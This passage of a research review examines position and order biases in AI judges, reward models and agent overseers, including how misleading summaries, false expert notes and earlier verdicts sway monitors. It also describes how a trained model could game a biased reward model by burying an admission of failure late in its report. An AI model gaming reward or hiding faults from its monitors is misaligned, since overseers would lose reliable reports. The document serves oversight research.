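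| Agent | Early evidence | Late evidence | Correct total | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | +3 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Y | +2 | −2 | 0 | +1 |

X did better work, but the judge prefers Y whichever transcript it reads first, so it passes the swap test with the wrong answer. The test would detect part of the problem if the judge weighted evidence by its position in the whole prompt rather than within each transcript, because swapping the transcripts would then change the weight of each one.

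A bias in side-by-side comparisons also doesn't show that a judge will be affected by the order of evidence within a single transcript. The judge may be favouring a label, as Claude-v1 favoured "Assistant A", and a single transcript has no such label. Even a preference for the first position itself doesn't establish that early evidence counts for more, because the direction of the preference can depend on the quality of the options.

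Experiments on the same models support this separation. In Hämäläinen's experiment, GPT-4o showed recency when it rated job candidates separately but leaned toward primacy when it compared them. Qwen3.8-27B was one of the judges barely affected when Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of answers. Yet when Bounite and Iklassov shuffled the evidence, it allowed some agent actions under one order and blocked them under another. They counted any conflict across several orders, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared, but doing well on the swap test didn't guarantee stable decisions about a single case.

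*AgentLens* (2026) is closer to agent oversight, because its judge compares the work of two coding agents side by side. When the researchers swapped the order of Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, the same agent still scored better on all five measures. They had chosen this pair for its large difference in quality, which makes position bias hardest to see, and they caution that the result doesn't rule it out. A fuller test would also keep both agents in their slots and reorder exchangeable evidence within one agent's transcript.

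## Reward models

A scalar reward model never reads two responses together, so swapping them can't change which one it prefers. This is why Ulusan and colleagues call scoring one proof at a time immune to position bias. The order of the content within a response can still matter, because of how the model arrives at its score. Its final linear layer, the reward head, takes the vector of a single token, usually the last, and converts it into the score:

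r = w · h + b

Here h is the last token's vector, and the weights w and constant b are the same for every text. In a model with a causal mask, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text.

The vector h therefore depends on the order of everything in the text. If a response presents the evidence for a conclusion and then the evidence against it, swapping the two parts changes h and may change the reward. Anything that makes early or late tokens more influential in a language model can also affect the reward.

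Scalar reward models may also be more prone to evidence-order effects than generative ones, because they can't reason in writing before scoring. Written reasoning nearly removed the order effect in Xue and colleagues' letter-counting test, and the single-number model in Igoe and colleagues' experiment showed the strongest primacy effect. But neither experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences.

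### Where the prompt lists the right answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five scalar reward models for position bias. Three came from the Skywork family, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard for reward models. The others were a Llama-based model from AllenAI and an older model built on DeBERTa.

In the multiple-choice test, the prompt contained a question and four options, A to D, and each response named one option. The researchers moved the correct option through all four positions and recorded how often the reward model gave the correct response the highest score. In the free-form test, the prompt listed the options in a sentence ("The answer is either…") and the response contained only the answer. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for school maths problems and for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.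 The multiple-choice columns give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. The free-form columns give the difference in accuracy between listing the correct answer first and listing it last.

| Reward model | Position favoured | Multiple choice, maths | Multiple choice, MMLU | Free-form, maths | Free-form, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Last | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
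| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | First | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | First | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | First | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | First | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

The researchers report that these standard deviations range from 2% to 28%, although their detailed results include values as low as 0.8. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time in two positions and 70% in the other two has a standard deviation of 10 points.

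The free-form test gives better evidence of a position effect than the multiple-choice test, where the response names a letter and a reward model might simply score responses containing "A" higher. In the free-form test, the options have no letters, and the correct response is identical wherever the prompt lists it.

Every model was more biased on maths than on MMLU. This may be because a reward model can recognise a correct fact but can't easily check a bare number without solving the problem. Position would then have more influence relative to content, as it does when a pairwise judge compares two similar answers. DeBERTa fits this explanation. In a separate test, it scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one of similar length only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

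The difference in direction fits the architectural account, since DeBERTa has no causal mask and the four models that favoured the first option have one. But DeBERTa is also older and was trained differently, so one such model is weak evidence. The base model clearly has some effect. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models went through the same training pipeline and had almost equal bias on multiple-choice maths, but their free-form gaps were 7.5 and 24.3 points.

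These experiments show that an option's position in a text can change a scalar reward, but the options are competing answers, not pieces of evidence about a single case.

### Projecting out the position

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward models. They collected last-token vectors for texts that list the correct answer first (h⁺) and texts that list it last (h⁻). The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a "position direction":

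p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / (length of that difference)

They then subtracted the part of each new vector that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The strength α was 1 in the position tests, which removes that part completely. For the multiple-choice test, they used a set of perpendicular directions representing the four positions and removed them all. Putting h′ into the reward formula shows what happens to the score:

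r′ = r − α(p · h)(w · p)

The correction depends on how far the text's vector lies along the position direction and how strongly the reward head responds to that direction. Suppose w · p is 0.5. A text that lists the correct answer first has p · h = 2 and scores 4, while the same text with the answer last has p · h = −2 and scores 2. The correction subtracts 1 from the first score and adds 1 to the second, so both become 3.

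The method worked much better for some models than others. On multiple-choice maths, it reduced DeBERTa's standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points and AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 10.8 to 7.9, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's almost unchanged (7.6 and 7.7). Across the five models and four datasets, it significantly reduced the bias in 9 of 20 multiple-choice comparisons and 10 of 20 free-form ones. It made the bias significantly worse in two of the free-form comparisons.

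Part of the reason may be that some models represent position along several directions. A single direction can capture a fixed bonus for one position, but not a tendency to give early evidence more weight. With that tendency, moving favourable evidence forward raises the score, and moving unfavourable evidence forward lowers it. In a sample with equal amounts of both, these effects would roughly cancel in the difference between the averages, leaving no clear direction to remove. The method may therefore work on answer options but fail on transcripts with mixed evidence.

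The correction reduced accuracy only slightly. The reported average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the results for individual models imply a corrected average of 69.6%. DeBERTa accounts for most of the loss, falling from 26.4% to 24.3%, while the other four models lost about 0.2 points on average. The researchers' formal test checked only that the loss was below 5 points. This is lenient, because 5 points is the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

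Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't measure changes in the size of the rewards. The correction reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses from 10.7 to 6.9, while its accuracy hardly changed. This reduction matters in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward, but not to a developer who just picks the highest-scoring response.

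Correcting for a bias can also create the opposite one. Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that some of these models penalise length. Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred a correct maths solution to an incorrect one 84.9% of the time when the correct one was concise, but 71.0% of the time when it was wordy. Developers who correct for position should therefore check the direction of any remaining bias as well as its size.

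### What happens with long inputs

All the texts in those position tests were short. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a reward model reads up to 128,000 tokens of context and chooses the better of two responses to a question about it. The table gives accuracy in percent by context length. Most of the tested models were generative.

| Model | 4k tokens | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
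|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after long-context training | 60.3 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

Random choice would score 50%, so losing the relevant evidence can't alone explain the models' very low scores. With long inputs, many models stopped following the required answer format, and some wrote explanations that contradicted their own verdicts. A scalar reward model can't make either mistake because it outputs only a number. This may be one reason the two scalar models in the experiment already had high accuracy before the training that helped Qwen3-8B so much, and gained only about 2 points from it.

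The rise at 128,000 tokens for Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B is also hard to interpret because the mix of tasks changes with length. Across the whole benchmark, question answering rises from 12% of cases at 4,000 tokens to 46% of the longest cases, while safety tasks fall from 24% to none. A better test would present the same cases with different amounts of irrelevant text.

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tests something closer to the oversight of agents. It uses records of models that read a long text in chunks and update their notes after each one. The judge receives the original text, two such records and their final answers, and has to choose the better record. Of the 12 judges with results by length, 11 were less accurate at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000, though the decline was seldom steady. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.9% at 8,000 tokens, 79.7% at 16,000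 and 68.8% at 128,000, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 65.4% to 35.8%. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 28.9% to 45.6% but never did better than chance.

The researchers also swapped the order of the two records. GLM-4.5-Air was consistent in 63% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 39% and Qwen2.5-7B in 24%. Random choice would produce 50% consistency, so the two lower figures point to position bias, perhaps combined with answers that the software couldn't read. Most judges became clearly inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens. The researchers separately measured accuracy with the better record in each position.

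| Judge | Long documents, better record first | Long documents, better record second | Dialogues, better record first | Dialogues, better record second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 84.1% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.6% | 39.6% | 58.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.5% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 52.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B was biased toward the first record on both documents and dialogues. The other two models were biased toward the first record on documents but toward the second on dialogues, so a developer who measured GLM-4.5-Air's bias on documents and corrected for it would make its bias on dialogues worse.

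Order had little effect when only one record led to a correct answer. When both answers were correct and the records differed only in the quality of the notes, the judges favoured the earlier record. This fits the pattern for ordinary pairs, where position matters most when the candidates are close in quality. The bias is a particular concern when a reward model is used to assess how an agent worked, because outcomes don't distinguish between two agents that both finished the task.

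The judges probably made some of the errors because they failed to find the relevant material. Adding short topic labels to each update of the notes raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy on dialogues from 62% to 76%. Neither benchmark tested the same piece of evidence at different positions within a record, so the fall in accuracy with length doesn't show which parts of a long text the judges neglected.

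### A reward that hardly changed with position

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, did move the evidence. Their method trains a model to answer questions about long documents and rewards it for quoting useful passages. A separate, frozen copy of Qwen3-4B calculates the reward for each quoted passage s, given the question x and document c:

reward = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s)

L is the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that Qwen3-4B gives to a token. L(s | x, c) is calculated with the question and document in the model's context, and L(s) is calculated with neither. If including them reduces L from 5 to 0.7, the reward is 0.86.

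Yu and colleagues worried that passages near the end of a document would be easier to predict and would therefore receive higher rewards. They kept the question, evidence and background text the same, and placed the evidence 5%, 50% or 95% of the way through. The average rewards were 0.86, 0.86 and 0.85, so position made almost no difference. In another test, they put two random identifiers in a document and asked about one of them. The relevant passage received the higher reward in every case, including after they swapped the positions of the two identifiers.

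This result is a good counterexample to the idea that any reward a transformer computes from a long text must favour the beginning or end. But the task was much easier than judging conduct, because Qwen3-4B only had to use a passage that appeared word for word in the document, without weighing it against conflicting evidence. Increases for some documents and decreases for others could also cancel out in the average. Qwen3-4B wasn't trained as a preference model for this role, so the result doesn't contradict the bias that Fein and colleagues found.

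An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the reward for quotations scored 36.2% on LongBench v2, a test of long-document understanding, compared with 31.8% for a model given the same prompts without that reward. This suggests that developers can sometimes avoid the problem by rewarding something easier to measure than overall quality.

### Models that score each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. No published experiment seems to have reordered the steps and scored them again. This is difficult because most steps use earlier results, but some solutions have steps that could go in either order. For example, a solution might calculate the cost of the adult tickets, then the cost of the child tickets, and then add them. Swapping the first two calculations shouldn't change whether either is correct. Researchers could plant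 an error in one of them and check whether the model catches it equally often in both places.

Research on other biases shows why early mistakes by these models matter. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), 73.1% of the steps in a widely used training set are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. Models trained on such data label too many steps as correct. Some developers use step scores to guide a search, keeping only the most promising partial solutions. If the reward model gives a wrong early step a high score, the search may continue from that step and discard the correct alternatives. The early error then has more effect than a late one, even if the reward model is equally accurate at every position. An experimenter could mistake this effect of the search for primacy in the model.

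An ordinary scalar reward model can also score steps if developers read its output at several points in the text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests this by subtracting the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one. These differences add up to the overall change in the score, so any order effect in that total remains.

One version of the method converts each score to a probability before subtracting, which would make credit depend on order even for an ideal judge. Suppose a step raises the raw score by 1.4. If the score starts at 0, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. If earlier steps have already raised the score to 3, the probability rises only from 95% to 99%. If a step must gain a fixed amount to count as correct, the same step might pass early in a solution and fail later. Subtracting the raw scores avoids this.

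### From a biased reward to a trained model

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of a model's responses while limiting how far the model departs from its starting point. The limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If π₀ is the starting model and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model π satisfies

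π(response) ∝ π₀(response) × exp(r / λ)

Suppose that a position bias adds δ to the reward of response a but not to that of response b. Training then multiplies the odds of a over b by an extra factor of

exp(δ / λ)

With δ = 0.2, the reward model's preference between two equally good responses shifts only from 50% to 55%. If λ = 0.1, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, and a trained model that would otherwise choose equally between them produces the favored response 88% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this mechanism for a different bias, which comes from the state of the human raters. According to the paper, the size of the effect in real systems is still unmeasured. Actual training may also stop well short of the ideal solution.

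For this to happen, the model in training must be able to choose responses that benefit from the bias. A model answering multiple-choice questions can pick the first option more often. A model writing a report can choose where to put its successes and failures. If the reward model gives more weight to early text, the model could earn a higher reward by moving an admission of failure from the first paragraph to the last, without doing better work.

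Candidate order works differently, because the model in training doesn't choose which slot its response goes into. Suppose a pairwise reward model compares each new response with a reference, and going first adds 2 to a response's log-odds of winning. Without this bonus, two responses might receive win probabilities of 0.62 and 0.82. If both always go first, they receive 0.92 and 0.97. The better response still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, which weakens the training signal. If the slots are random, two responses exactly as good as the reference receive 0.88 and 0.12 when one goes first and the other goes second. This noise averages out over many comparisons but can push individual updates in the wrong direction.

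*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* randomises the order when collecting rewards, so that no position has a lasting advantage. Developers can also reduce the bias while training the reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes training that rewards a judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

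In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a generative reward model for creative writing at first favoured the second response. During its own reinforcement learning, its choices moved toward an even split on average, but the split kept varying from one training batch to the next until the developers added a weighting to counter position bias. An even split could also result from opposite biases on different prompts cancelling out.

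No published experiment seems to have shown that a reward model's position preference carries over to models trained with it. Fein and colleagues did not test whether trained models learn the biases they found. Their closest test was for length, where they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. Their length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. They did not repeat this test for position.

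*LongRM* gives evidence that a reward model's weaknesses on long inputs can affect training. The researchers generated two responses to each of 4,000 prompts about long documents, had a reward model choose one, and trained a model on the chosen responses. Performance improved when the reward model had long-context training, but ordinary short-context reward models did not guide training effectively. The experiment does not show whether the position of evidence contributed to this difference.

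A direct test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the original reward model and one with a version corrected for position. Researchers could then shuffle the options in new questions and measure how often each copy picks the first. They could also compare where the copies put bad news in their reports. They would need to adjust the KL penalty, because a correction that shrinks the rewards also weakens training. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correction reduced reward differences by about a third, which has roughly the same effect as making the penalty's weight, λ, 1.5 times as large. Without that adjustment, the copy trained with the corrected reward model might look less biased only because it had learned less.

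## Long transcripts and the influence of earlier verdicts

Judges that oversee agents read longer and more uneven material than most order experiments use. A transcript may contain dozens of routine steps, such as listing folders and opening files, and only one or two that show whether the agent behaved well. It usually ends with the agent's account of what it did. If the judge scores several steps or transcripts in one context, it also reads its earlier verdicts.

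*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) used three language models to rate how much each turn of a failed dialogue or agent run contributed to the failure. The models rated few turns as important, and those tended to come late. Recency bias in the models could produce the same pattern, which is one reason a person also rated 50 of the records.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that faults entered early, often before the step that human annotators had labelled decisive. A mistake at step 3 may have no visible consequence until step 30, and a judge then has to connect two distant parts of the transcript. In most of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that should have stopped the work, but no agent acted on it.

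Longer runs are harder to judge. In *StepShield* (2026), an AI judge's rate of timely detection fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. The judge did slightly better with the previous five steps in its context (0.59) than with the whole history (0.55), perhaps because irrelevant early steps distracted it. Neither comparison changed the order of the steps, so these results show an effect of length rather than order.

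Late material can also deserve more weight. According to *Amulet*, which studies judges of long conversations, people change their intent from one turn to the next 60% to 70% of the time. A judge that gives the latest request priority over an earlier one may therefore be following a change in what the person wants.

### A run of earlier verdicts

*AMEL* is the largest test of carry-over effects. Temkit made 84,088 calls to twelve models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Temkit presented each of the 63 test items alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers recorded as the model's own. These answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each combination ten times.

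A history changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations. Relative to its spread, the effect was more than twice as large on items that a model answered inconsistently without a history as on items where it always gave the same answer. A history therefore had the most effect on borderline cases, where people most need a reliable judge.

The five-point shift toward the majority answer that Temkit reports doesn't fit the paper's own formula:

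bias score = share of target answers after the history − share of target answers without it

The target is "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history. A positive score means the model moved toward the target. The average score was about −5 points, which combines three quite different results.

| History | Target answer | Average score | Change in "yes" answers |
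|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "No" | −11 points | +11 points |
| Balanced | "No" | −10 points | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "Yes" | +5 points | +5 points |

By this formula, every kind of history made "yes" more common, but a run of "no" increased it about 6 points more than a run of "yes" did. This difference is a shift away from the verdict repeated in the run.

Other results in the paper support this reading. When GPT-4.1 Nano reviewed code without a history, the probability that its answer began with "yes" was 0.13, and both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories raised it. The same model rejected five angry forum comments, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard", in all ten runs without a history. After a history of ten mostly "no" answers, it accepted all five every time. Temkit has released the full set of responses, so recounting the "yes" answers could settle the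 direction of the effect.

Psychologists call a shift toward earlier items *assimilation* and a shift away from them *contrast*. Neither is a form of primacy or recency, because a verdict on someone else's code is not evidence about the code under review and should not affect its assessment, wherever the verdict appears.

### Five turns or fifty

The shift was about as large after five earlier questions as after fifty. If the judge had slowly learned a pattern from its own answers, the shift would have grown with the number of questions. It seems more likely that the model changes its standard as soon as it is working through a series. Results from a finer test of answer probabilities were mixed, as the shift levelled off cleanly by five turns in GPT-4.1 Nano but not in Llama 3.2 3B.

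The conversation's length explains only part of the shift. Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgments of code with 50 factual exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. The share of "no" answers fell by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 18 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 30 and 45 points after the balanced judgments.

Temkit also tested whether it mattered where the biased turns appeared. The same two models read 50-turn conversations with five "no" answers at the start, at the end or spread throughout, and the other 45 turns were balanced. The average scores were −36, −39 and −38 points, and Temkit concluded that position is irrelevant. But 50 balanced turns with no extra "no" answers had produced scores of −30 and −45 in these models, an average of about −38. The five biased turns seem to have had no effect in any position, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a difference between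 positions.

Temkit excluded the roughly 7% of responses that contained no clear "yes" or "no". Exclusions were more common without a history (9.7%) than after a mostly-"no" history (6.3%), so they may have affected the comparison. Most of the excluded responses came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional answers. When Temkit filled in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways, the standardised effect changed from −0.17 to −0.03 in one case and −0.32 in the other, so it stayed negative but its size is uncertain.

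Temkit notes other limits. All the items were in English and required a yes-or-no answer, and the study included no comparison with people. Temkit wrote the items, and five outside annotators agreed poorly about which pieces of code were good, borderline or bad. The earlier verdicts were all correct, so the results may not apply to a history that contains incorrect ones.

In a separate experiment, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers in the history. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, but the good items came first and the bad ones last, so a perfect judge's answers would have shown a similar rise.

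### Why carry-over can go either way

The verdict and the facts of an earlier case can shift a judge's decision in opposite directions. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with refund and claim requests. Before deciding each of 65 borderline requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read three past cases, each a near-copy of the new request with a few details changed. The table shows how often it approved the new request.

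| Decision recorded for the past cases | Facts of the past cases supported approval | Facts of the past cases supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions in earlier cases from "denied" to "approved" raised approval of the current case by 41.7 percentage points on average. When no decisions were recorded, earlier cases whose facts supported approval lowered it by 26.2 points. For example, a customer who has played a game for three hours may look less deserving when compared with three customers who played for less than two hours. When the recorded decisions were correct, the effects of the decisions and the facts partly cancelled, and approval was 44.1% after approved cases and 28.7% after denied ones.

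Three people judged 39 of the requests, and the contrast was 24.6 points for those they would approve and 23.3 for those they would deny. This is evidence against the contrast being a sensible inference about what the new request lacks, because such an inference should mainly lower approval of requests that ought to fail.

When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9.0 points, while the contrast was still 22.3. These effects work in opposite directions, so the net shift was about 13 points away from the earlier verdicts. This may explain the direction of the AMEL results, since those histories also consisted of different items.

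Yao and colleagues also had the model decide three clear-cut cases itself before each of 32 borderline requests. Approval of the borderline requests was 9.4 points lower after three cases that deserved approval than after three that deserved denial. The 95% confidence interval runs from −26.8 to +5.4, so this result alone doesn't establish a contrast effect.

If the same pattern holds for transcripts, the bias from earlier verdicts depends on what the judge has just read. Repeated runs of one task produce nearly identical transcripts, so the next verdict might move toward the earlier one. In a mixed batch of tasks, the next verdict might move away from the earlier one instead.

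### An earlier score for the same work

A judge's running score, unlike a verdict on another case, may summarise relevant evidence, so using it can be reasonable. To isolate the harmful part of an earlier score's influence, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave judges randomly chosen earlier scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score below 4, the threshold for acceptance. Seven models gave lower ratings with this information than without it. Ratings fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The share of texts that met the threshold fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

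The size of the earlier score made little difference in the models whose answer probabilities the researchers examined. If these models had simply adjusted from an anchor, they would have given lower ratings after an earlier score of 1 than after a 3. GPT-4.1 in particular seemed to respond to being told that the text had failed before. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test high earlier scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good early score would raise the ratings of later bad work.

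The effect appeared in classification as well as numerical scores. On a company's classification data, a wrong earlier label led judges to change about 10% of their correct answers to match it. In Zeng and Zhang's clinical experiment, the model's own earlier estimate also influenced its next one. Both results make anchoring plausible in a judge that updates its score as it reads a transcript, but neither experiment tested such a judge.

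### A false verdict before the review

An agentic judge can check claims itself, which should protect it from a misleading introduction. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges that could read an agent's full trajectory, run code and inspect files or databases. The roughly 980 tasks came from five datasets and included moving files, migrating databases, fixing software and checking claims on the web. Separate checks had established whether the agent succeeded at each task.

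Each judge reviewed a task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added to the judge's instructions a note in which a domain expert confidently reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge review the task three more times. The counts below combine the five datasets.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that changed | Wrong verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
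| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

Some verdicts would have changed by chance, since even a majority of three can vary. The researchers didn't repeat the reviews without a note to measure this, but chance probably explains only a small part of the changes, because only 8% of correct verdicts overall changed after a much weaker note from someone who had "only skimmed" the work, compared with 26% after the expert's note.

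All four judges changed a larger share of their wrong verdicts than of their correct ones. So the evidence they gathered seems to have partly protected their correct verdicts, although the judges may also have been less certain about the cases they got wrong.

Deferring to an expert isn't necessarily an error, since an expert's opinion is normally evidence and the judges had no way to know that the note was false. But the amount of weight they gave it matters. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge found all 200 records and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same records and acknowledged that the migration looked successful, but still failed the run with 70% confidence.

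If those figures are probabilities, the odds of success fell by a factor of 231, from 99:1 to 3:7. That would be justified only if the judge believed such experts are right more than 99.5% of the time. Another three-model panel classified the harmful changes. It attributed 75% of Opus's and 67% of Sonnet's to this kind of deference, in which the judge reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it. The open-weight judges more often invented support for the note or stopped investigating too soon.

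This is good evidence that an early claim can still influence a judge that has read facts contradicting it. It doesn't show a primacy effect, because the note differed from the later evidence in content and authority as well as position. The researchers did vary the position of a similar note in another test, in which Sonnet marked the types of error that a trajectory contained. The table shows how many of the remaining error types Sonnet added because of the note.

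| Position of the note | Speaker | Share of remaining error types added |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | System | 77% |
| End of the trajectory | User | 66% |
| End of the trajectory | Assistant | 43% |
| Five places in the trajectory | Assistant | 34% |
| Twenty-five places in the trajectory | Assistant | 42% |

The two single notes at the end were in the same position, but their effects differed by 22 points, so the speaker clearly matters. The 11-point difference between the instructions and the final user message could come from position, the speaker or both. To test for primacy, Brown and colleagues would have to put the same user message before and after the trajectory.

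### How little direct evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that places the same incident early, midway and late in an otherwise fixed agent transcript and compares the judge's verdicts. The closest studies ask judges to find faults, and their results are easy to mistake for order effects.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o had to identify the decisive step in failed customer-service runs. The correct step was usually a late one, where the agent gave up. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the correct step 6 times. These early choices aren't clear evidence of primacy, because the prompt hadn't explained that "decisive" meant the point of giving up. With an open model as the judge, a clearer prompt moved the average choice from 14% to 54% of the way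 through the run in one set of cases, and from 28% to 73% in another. Under the original prompt, the judge had largely taken "decisive" to mean the original cause.

Judging actions one at a time can also favour early steps. Some of the judges described in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) receive the trajectory gradually and assess each new action. If such a judge stops at the first action it considers decisive and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, it has only a 38% chance (0.95 to the power of 19) of reaching a real fault at step 20. Its answers would skew towards early steps even if it read every step equally well.

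There is slightly more evidence about closing summaries. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct six-step runs by a customer-support agent, put a single fault into copies of them, and compared a judge's verdict on each copy with its verdict on the original. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's closing reply was the same as in the original. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so it was not detecting the faults.

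When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it caught all 200 faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent reported the authorised refund amount in its closing reply, although it had paid out more. The judge caught these faults despite the false statement, and the mismatch may even have helped it notice them.

The instruction also mattered. When the model received every step but was told to assess only the reply, the difference between its flag rates for the faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. The step-checking judge was also poor at checking the reply itself. When Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to otherwise correct runs, the judge caught one promise every time but the other three only once in 42 runs.

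These runs were very short, and each type of fault occurred at a different point in the procedure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a fault's position from the effect of its type. Several common claims about overseers are therefore extrapolated from other tasks.

| Claim about judges of long transcripts | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| They overlook incidents in the middle | Older models found facts less reliably in the middle of long texts | Verdicts on the same incident at different depths |
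| They favour late events when the context window is nearly full | Six open models answered questions about long texts | Verdicts on an agent's conduct |
| A favourable closing summary hides earlier faults | Mohammadi's six-step runs | Honest and misleading summaries of the same long run |
| A low early score drags down later scores | Kapetanovic and colleagues' short texts | Running scores over a transcript |
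| Verdicts on other runs affect the next verdict | Temkit's yes-or-no items and Yao and colleagues' refund requests | Whole transcripts judged in one context |

Mohammadi's method could fill the first and third gaps. Researchers could lengthen the runs with harmless steps, place one fault early, midway or late, and write a closing summary that reports the fault accurately, omits it or misleads the reader about it. Comparing these nine versions of each run, along with matching fault-free controls, would show whether the fault's position affects detection and whether a misleading summary reduces detection more for early faults than for late ones.

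## Controls and what they cost

Developers can reduce order effects without knowing exactly what causes them. Most controls either change the judge's input or combine several of its judgments, and each control reduces only some of the effects.

| Control | Effect it addresses | Tested on AI judges with | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | Evidence order, candidate order | Candidates and score options | One call per order |
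| Order-insensitive attention | Evidence order, candidate order | Candidates | Access to the model's weights, plus running time or training |
| Scoring pieces separately | Evidence order | Nothing yet, so inferred | One call per piece, and lost context |
| Fresh context for each case | Carry-over | Yes-or-no questions | Repeated instructions |
| Interleaving different cases | Carry-over | Yes-or-no questions, three small models | Almost nothing |
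| Withholding earlier scores | Carry-over | Short texts | Rereading the evidence |
| Comparing a running score with a final one | Evidence order (detection only) | Criminal cases, in part | One more judgment |

### Averaging over orders

The judge reads the same case in several orders, and software averages the scores. If every piece of evidence appears in each position equally often, all pieces get the same average weight. For example, a judge with position weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 would give each of five pieces an average weight of 0.64. This removes the order effect, but the judge still underrates the evidence. A piece with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move its estimate from 50% to 71% instead of the correct 80%.

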